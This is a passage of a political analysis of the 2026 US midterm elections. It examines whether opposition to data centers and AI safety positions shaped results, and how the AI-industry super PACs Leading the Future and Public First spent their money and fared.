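The measures included bans, temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use and advisory votes. None of the types that news reports describe would change how a company tests a model or what it must tell the government. A developer barred from building in one Ohio town could still train the same model in another state.

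People's stated reasons for opposing data centers also have little to do with catastrophic risk. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centers explained their reasons in their own words. The environment came up most, in 28% of responses. Quality of life, such as noise, came up in 15%, and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and this group included people with every kind of complaint about AI, so the share thinking of loss of control must have been smaller.

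The same researchers found that people who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have helped Democrats somewhat, though some voters may have picked up their opposition from candidates they already liked. The exit polls suggest the effect was limited. Most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

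### Winners who want AI safety laws

Scott Wiener, Abdul El-Sayed and William Lawrence, all Democrats, will enter Congress in January with unusually strong positions on AI safety. All three had other advantages in their races.

Wiener wrote California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, and no incoming member has a longer record on frontier AI. But he won a House seat in San Francisco, one of the most Democratic places in the country. Public First, a network that favors AI regulation, also gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

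El-Sayed won Michigan's Senate race, a harder contest. His AI plan builds on the superintelligence ban proposed by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar. He was also defending a Democratic seat in a year when his party gained nine seats elsewhere.

Lawrence's victory, in a Michigan House district that a Republican had won in 2024, is the most interesting of the three. Crowell & Moring reports that he called for a pause on AI development. But he centered his campaign on opposition to local data centers, so his win has the same problem as the exit poll, because his voters may have cared about the data centers and not the pause.

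The national result can also be explained without AI. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and took control of the Senate. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", and its exit polls found most voters unhappy with his tariffs, his immigration policy and the war with Iran. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) ranked inflation as the main reason for the loss, with corruption close behind. A Democrat who never mentioned AI would have had a good chance of winning in most of these places.

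A fair test would compare candidates like Lawrence with Democrats in similar districts who ignored the subject. The three victories do show that a candidate can call for strict limits on AI and still win, including in a competitive state.

### What the AI money bought

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Each group has one arm that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans.

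The table takes total spending and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The filings come from two pages of the writer Molly White's Citation Needed tracker, *Leading the Future* and *Networks*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million together | Anthropic, chiefly |
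| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Independent expenditures in federal filings | $37.3 million by late November | $20.8 million by July |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Independent expenditures are payments for advertising and other material that openly supports or opposes a candidate. The totals are higher, probably because they include staff, general advertising about AI and, for Public First, spending after July.

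Neither network's finances are fully public. Both have a nonprofit arm that doesn't have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke federal disclosure rules. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to Public First's nonprofit on the condition that none of it go to elections. But such a gift can still free up other money for elections.

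Leading the Future did better on paper, with 85% of its candidates elected, but largely because it backed people who were going to win anyway. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. When Leading the Future took risks in November, it mostly lost. Its biggest bet was $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It also spent over $500,000 each on Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost.

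Public First had the same trouble with Republicans, but did better with Democrats. Its winning candidates include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. By July, three-quarters of Public First's independent expenditures had supported Democrats, compared with 28% of Leading the Future's over the whole campaign. In a Democratic wave, a network that backed more Democrats would probably do well in competitive races whatever it stood for.

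#### The Bores race

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic House primary in Manhattan, which Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost in June. By Sledge's count, they spent $21.3 million on him, about 42% of their total primary spending. Leading the Future spent about $8 million attacking him, and Public First spent roughly $15 million supporting him.

Bores's loss doesn't clearly show that writing AI laws ends careers, though lobbyists and legislators could easily read it that way. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters weren't choosing between regulation and no regulation. More AI money was also spent for Bores than against him, which makes it hard to say that money beat him.

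Leading the Future may have lost a lot of support in getting this result. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported.

Leading the Future's spending also did not reliably win agreement from the candidates it backed. The group spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its most expensive successes, wants federal guardrails.

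The networks may still get something for their spending, because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. Leading the Future needs only 41 senators to agree with it to block a bill. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, expects members to be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money. That is plausible for data centers, where voters' views are clear, but less certain for a dispute over who audits a safety framework, which few voters will follow.

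These totals exclude spending by Meta and Guardrails Alliance. Meta put $45 million into one super PAC to fight state AI bills and planned $65 million more for two others, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Guardrails Alliance, which is critical of the AI industry, spent over $1 million against Rep. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. Even with these sums included, AI groups did not dominate election spending. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

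### The campaigns of late 2026

Advocates have kept campaigning since the election. AP reported that a group called Irreplaceable started a campaign in the first week of December to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least $1 million. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that Congress is slow and needs a pause to write good laws. The group modeled itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons. That movement won referendums in several states in 1982, but the two governments never agreed to a freeze.

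Other groups are asking for less. Leadership Now Project, an organization of business leaders, published a plan in November that would require incident reports, set liability rules and let the government stop the release of models with catastrophic risks. The Tech Oversight Project wants Democrats to question technology executives at public hearings and pass laws on AI, data centers and social media.

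Election spending will continue too. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and intends to take part in the 2028 campaign. Guardrails Alliance has said it will oppose candidates the industry backs.
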